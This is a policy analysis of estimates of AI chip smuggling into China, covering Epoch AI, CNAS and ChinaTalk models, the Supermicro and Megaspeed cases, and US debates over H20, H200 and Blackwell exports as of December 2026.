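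The model also includes a cloud route, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips in bulk and passes some of them on. Grunewald and Fist assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give about 63,000 chips a year, and the extremes give 4,000 and nearly 1 million. The researchers assigned a 75% chance that smugglers use only the vendor route on a large scale and a 20% chance that they use both. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they represented with random noise. Adding the cloud route and the noise raises the median from about 118,000 to about 140,000.

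Sources give different ranges around that median. Grunewald and Fist wrote "10,000 to several hundred thousand". ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of about 17,500 to 780,000, and Epoch AI gives 20,000 to 800,000 in its text and 17,000 to 772,000 in a table. These probably all describe the same simulation, since anyone can rerun its public code and each run draws new random numbers. Grunewald and Fist also wrote that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but an interval that starts below 20,000 supports only their weaker claim elsewhere that the number is more likely than not above 100,000. They also expected their method to understate the difficulty of smuggling, because they modelled how it could succeed but not how it could fail.

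As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. But only some sellers on one of the three sites gave a quantity, and some listings were probably fake. Sellers may also have advertised the same chips more than once, while the largest deals probably never appear online. The total also counts chips on offer in December 2024, whereas the model estimates sales over a year. The listings can establish only that a black market exists, and Grunewald and Fist mainly use them as evidence of that.

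### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion and resale

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate based on diversion with another based on resale. The two should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate channel and then find a buyer.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e:

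smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged volume. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000. Both cases are largely unproven, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes reports are about 80% accurate overall. Using the middle of each range, these assumptions reduce the alleged total from 282,000 to about 153,000 H100e.

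The detection rate then has a far larger effect than any of these discounts.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total with allegations at face value (H100e) | Total after discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median diversion of about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, from 80% to 10%, produces nearly the same range.

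Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval for that rate of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably matches the simulation, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. The difference affects the low end of the estimate more than the middle.

The median detection rate of 25% draws on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody can check the rate without knowing how much smuggling there is. It also isn't clear that one rate can describe a trade in which two cases dominate, since a single undiscovered operation the size of Supermicro's would lower the true rate considerably.

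A newly detected case does not necessarily raise the estimated total, because the total already includes undetected smuggling. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, that is about 17,000 H100e. If the shipments took place before the end of 2025 and the detection rate stays at 25%, the case adds 68,000 H100e to the total. But the total may already count some of these servers as undetected smuggling, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay the same.

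The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The indictment was good evidence for a higher minimum, but how much it should have raised the median depends on how much undiscovered smuggling the simulation already allowed for.

Epoch AI's resale estimate relies heavily on CNAS's. Epoch AI uses the same range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025. It also keeps the range of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, but raises the upper limit to 40,000 for the months of 2025 when the H20 was banned. It then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through traders whom journalists could find, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

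Epoch AI improves on one part of the CNAS method by letting each vendor's sales vary individually while also rising and falling with the market. Drawing a single average sales figure for all vendors makes the range of estimates unrealistically wide, because every vendor is large or small at the same time, while drawing a separate figure for each vendor makes it too narrow, because the differences cancel out.

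The combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale median than to the diversion median, even though Epoch AI gives diversion more weight. This happens because averaging random draws from two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors. But several cases appear in both, and the Supermicro servers may overlap with the chips that the Financial Times found on sale, so the low end of 290,000 is less reliable than it looks.

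The three groups' estimates are closer in chips than in computing power:

| Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI made this comparison and converted the CNAS chips to H100e itself. It assumes a newer mix of smuggled chips than CNAS does. About 83% of its 2024 chips are H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% for CNAS, and roughly half of its 2025 chips are Blackwells. ChinaTalk counted each CNAS chip as one H100e, which makes its total about 37,000 H100e higher than Epoch AI's conversion would. Because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI reused CNAS inputs, the broad agreement among the three estimates does not independently confirm them.

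### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Prosecutors allege that people linked to Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly reached China. At the case's average price, those servers amount to about 29,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), a fifth of the 141,000 on Epoch AI's list.

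One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that a Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and that the court has moved his trial to March 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Patel also reports an allegation that Sun and another man moved serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. If they did, even a physical inspection could have missed the diversion.

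Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from this gap of 50,000 chips, which would amount to 111,000 H100e because most seem to be Blackwells. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could chips in transit or stored at sites that Nvidia did not inspect. With a 25% detection rate and its other discounts unchanged, Epoch AI's diversion estimate would be about 430,000 H100e if none of these chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

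Megaspeed denies any diversion and says reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But in a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation and said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

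Nvidia has also rejected the smuggling claims more broadly, saying in an earlier statement quoted by Tom's Hardware that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". This is hard to maintain after Sun's guilty plea, and the Commerce and Justice departments now count 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. According to Patel, Nvidia also says it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If that is true, its failure to find diversion is little evidence of how much there is.

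### Customs records

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on vendor counts or a detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

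Smuggling would produce this kind of mismatch. Selling the banned chips inside China isn't illegal, so an importer there has little reason to disguise them, while an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to. At the Supermicro case's price per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher, the same sum would buy 90,000 to 120,000. These chips may include some from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so adding them all to Epoch AI's list could count some chips twice.

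Two countries' trade records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Goods may pass through a free-trade zone without entering the export statistics, or the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Broad customs categories also make the figures hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. But the customs heading for AI servers also covers laptops, and many of the servers may have gone to Malaysia's own new data centres.

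Company accounts can be even more misleading, because they may record sales by where customers are billed rather than where the chips are delivered. Many of Nvidia's customers handle billing in Singapore and have the hardware delivered elsewhere. Grunewald and Fist treated the 18% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue billed to Singapore as exports to Singapore, and suggested that a reasonable share of the chips really went to China. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of total revenue, so the 18% figure overstates the chips reaching Singapore more than ninefold. This mistake doesn't affect the median of 140,000, because the CNAS model doesn't use Nvidia's revenue.

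Documented shipments alone give far smaller numbers than any of the models. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

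Seizures are small too. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that customs officers found 72 servers labelled as computer parts at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in June. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Together, the two shipments are worth about 0.3% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which would be worth about $8.5 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case.

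## How the estimates are used in US export-control decisions

US officials have had to decide which chips can be sold to China while these estimates were still in dispute. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called that number "significantly off the mark" and put the year's output at 805,000.

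### What the 200,000 may have counted

The two figures may count different things. The 805,000 includes chips built from dies that TSMC had already made for Huawei. In the remarks Reuters reported, Kessler did not say whether his figure included them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the TSMC dies alone were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs across 2024 and 2025. If Kessler meant only chips with newly made Chinese dies, both figures could be right, because SMIC could have supplied the dies for 200,000 chips and the TSMC stockpile could have supplied those for the other 605,000.

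That reading is plausible given SMIC's production capacity. At a 20% die yield and with 75% of packages surviving assembly, 200,000 910Cs require about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month. This is 14% of the 20,000 wafers a month that CSIS attributed to SMIC's 7-nanometre process in early 2025. Patel and colleagues agree that Ascend chips got a fairly small share.

But a difference in definitions can't explain the whole dispute, because Patel and colleagues based their objection on SMIC's capacity. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for at least a million Ascends, many of which would never get memory. They also wrote that Huawei's output would have been "much lower" without the TSMC dies. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if SMIC could supply dies for a million chips and memory was the limit, Huawei's 2025 output would have been only slightly lower without TSMC's.

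Others doubt that SMIC was making Ascend chips in volume. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) notes that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies. It lists five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is Nvidia's flagship chip of 2025, and the paper counts five 910Cs as one B300, so the lowest estimate equals Kessler's 200,000 chips. The highest estimate is SemiAnalysis's.

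### Opposite conclusions from the same number

Kessler presented his low figure as a warning, telling Congress that China was catching up quickly and that the United States should not have a "false sense of security". Opponents of chip sales take low Chinese output as proof that the controls work. They add that, because output is low, American chips would make up a large part of China's supply if sales were allowed.

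People who favour selling Nvidia chips to China tend to stress Huawei's strength. They argue that if Huawei can supply China anyway, refusing to sell denies China little and Nvidia loses its market there. SemiAnalysis had the highest of IFP's five estimates, yet Patel and colleagues argued there that Washington should tighten the memory controls and hold back better Nvidia chips, because Huawei's high output depended on foreign memory that was about to run out.

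Huawei's output therefore can't settle whether to sell. The relevant quantity is the compute China would have with a sale, minus what it would have without one:

added compute = US chips sold − Huawei chips displaced − smuggled chips displaced − rented chips displaced

Most of the argument is about how many Huawei chips a sale of American ones would displace. In the short run the number is probably close to zero, because Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make. Tom's Hardware reports that even Huawei's 2026 target for the Ascend 950PR would fall short of demand. IFP adds that Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

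How much displacement could offset a sale also depends on the sale's size. A million H200s provide about 1 million H100e, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 output, so China would gain computing power that year even if Huawei stopped production entirely. A million H20s provide only 150,000 H100e, which would be offset if Huawei made about 200,000 fewer 910Cs.

The case for displacement is stronger over several years, because it works through software. Lennart Heim noted in August 2025 that AMD's chips match Nvidia's in specifications but have less than 5% of the market, since developers write for Nvidia's software. Blocking the H20 pushes Chinese developers towards Huawei's software. Tom's Hardware describes something like this in April 2026, when DeepSeek released its V4 model optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, after giving Huawei early access and Nvidia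 none. American controls were only part of the cause, because Beijing was also pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

Legal sales would also replace some compute that China already gets by other routes. A company that can buy H200s has less reason to pay black-market prices or rent chips in Malaysia. China's available compute would therefore grow by less than the chips sold provide, but China would own hardware that a foreign cloud provider can't switch off.

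### Heim's comparison and the choice of unit

Heim also compared the number of chips. TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025) summarises his point as 200,000 Ascends against the 700,000 to 1 million H20s that Nvidia was trying to ship to China that year, or up to five H20s for every Ascend. The result depends on the measure and on whose Huawei estimate is used.

| Chips | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (million terabytes per second) |
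|---|---|---|
| 700,000 H20s | 105,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 154,000 | 0.6 |
| 653,000 Ascend 910Cs | 503,000 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second for an H20 and 3.2 for a 910C, the latter from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A million H20s and 200,000 910Cs have about the same total arithmetic performance, but the H20s have more than six times the bandwidth. The last row uses SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs for 2025, which gives Huawei a decisive lead in arithmetic performance but still leaves the H20s with nearly twice the bandwidth.

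The H20 could therefore seem a minor concession to someone worried about China training larger models, but a major one to someone worried about China running models for many users. Training and running models are becoming harder to separate, because reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, consists largely of having a model generate answers. Patel and colleagues made this point about the H20 in 2025.

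Heim made the comparison while working at RAND, a research organisation that gets much of its money from the US government. He worked there from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He is now an independent researcher who advises governments and AI companies, and he is still one of RAND's outside forecasters. RAND's own reports on the subject focus on policy. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* lists *Full Stack*, a June 2025 study of China's industrial policy for AI, and Heim's guide to the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration plan to control chip exports worldwide.

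### The cases against the B30A and the H200

After the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the next question was whether to allow sales of the B30A, a proposed chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The B30A had one logic die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as the B300, and Nvidia was expected to charge about half the price. IFP argued that a buyer could install twice as many. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally capable one built from B300s.

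IFP then estimated how much new compute each country would get in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, that the United States would get 75% of those that did not go to China, and that China would make 167,000 itself.

| Scenario for 2026 | US compute divided by China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of planned US chips smuggled | about 11 to 12 |
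| B30A sales at Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the controls | 4 |
| Most aggressive sales by all US chip companies | about 0.9 |

The Huawei estimate affects the first row much more than the third. If China made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the American lead without exports would fall from 31 times to about 15, but the lead with B30A sales would only fall from 4 to about 3.5. Smuggling also has a large effect. IFP's 4% figure for smuggling amounts to about 1 million H100e in a year, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, so the second row probably understates the American lead. The ratios exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

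President Trump declined to approve the B30A, but on 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the older H200. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations responded with *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues that fear of Huawei partly drove the decision and was misplaced. He calculated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it made 800,000, 2 million and 4 million chips in those years.

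McGuire described his extreme case for 2025, 800,000 chips, as double the highest public estimate, but it was close to the central estimate of 805,000 that SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier. He attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which appears to be its forecast for 2026. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because 5% is still a small share.

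McGuire's sales forecast matters more. He assumed that Nvidia would ship 3 million H200s to China in 2026, and found that this would exceed what China could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The January 2026 rule was narrower, and IFP thinks it could permit a million chips. Those would provide less computing power than the roughly 1.3 million H100e in McGuire's high case for Huawei that year, so "two-to-three-year boost" overstates the effect of sales at that volume.

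Nvidia replies that the controls have lost it the Chinese market without stopping China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2026 that the policy had "already largely backfired" and that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. Bernstein analysts put its 2024 share at 66%. The share did fall, but by the time Huang spoke, Washington had licensed H200 sales and Beijing was holding them back. Officials have also defended sales as part of a trade bargain, an argument that does not depend on any estimate of Huawei's output. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials.

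Most participants have some stake in the answer. Nvidia would gain directly from sales to China, and SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote most of these controls. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded IFP, CNAS, Epoch AI and AI research at RAND. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI developer that supports strict controls. These ties are a reason to check the assumptions on each side, and most of the think tanks' assumptions are public.

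### A forecast that depended on two governments

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire AI chips equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Chinese-made Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. On IFP's measure, which counts 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 is worth nearly four H100s, so his forecast implies roughly 700,000 legally imported H200s.

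By May, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to Chinese buyers. Tom's Hardware explains that American licences required those buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly overseas. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that the number of licensed buyers was still growing.

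Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 H200s that Washington had cleared each of them to buy. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland and allowed shipments to Hong Kong. That may not help much, because Hong Kong cannot power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

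The 20,000 confirmed chips are about 3% of the H200s in Grunewald's forecast. More may have arrived since, but Nvidia's November outlook for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, so American reluctance doesn't seem to be the reason for the low sales.

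With so few H200s and everything else as forecast, China would acquire about 133,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of Grunewald's interval. His total may still be reasonably close, because he also expected far fewer Ascends than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents, nearly three times his figure, and using it instead raises the total to about 285,000. His overestimate of H200s and underestimate of Ascends would then nearly cancel out, and a policymaker who looked only at the total would miss that most of the new compute came from Chinese chips.

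The small deliveries also count against a prediction by opponents of sales. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink. But Beijing kept out most H200s too, even though the H200 is a much better chip than the H20. It seems to have valued a protected market for Huawei more than these analysts expected, at least while Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

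### The rules and bills in December 2026

At the start of December, American companies could still sell H200s to China case by case, but administration policy still barred sales of Blackwell chips. Congress was close to writing the Blackwell restriction into law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

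Senator Tim Scott agreed to the chip measures on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and leave the H200 rule in place. Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants Congress to leave the chip measures out of the NDAA to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

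Some of these proposals would also produce data that outside analysts now have to guess at. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one design, a chip answers a coded query from servers in known places. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay in the answer limits how far away the chip can be. This check could expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Patel and colleagues call location tracking "technically intractable and easy to bypass" and think it is easier to inspect chips in Malaysia than in China.

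The House version of the AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify congressional committees before it licenses chip sales to China, much as it does for arms sales. These notifications would show how many chips Washington has approved, and for whom. Analysts would also need shipment reports, because deliveries can lag far behind approvals, as the H200 licences show.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for rented chips that would require American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are and report any that train large models. These reports could cover Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, but they would miss deals like Tencent's with a Japanese cloud provider unless Japan adopted a similar rule.
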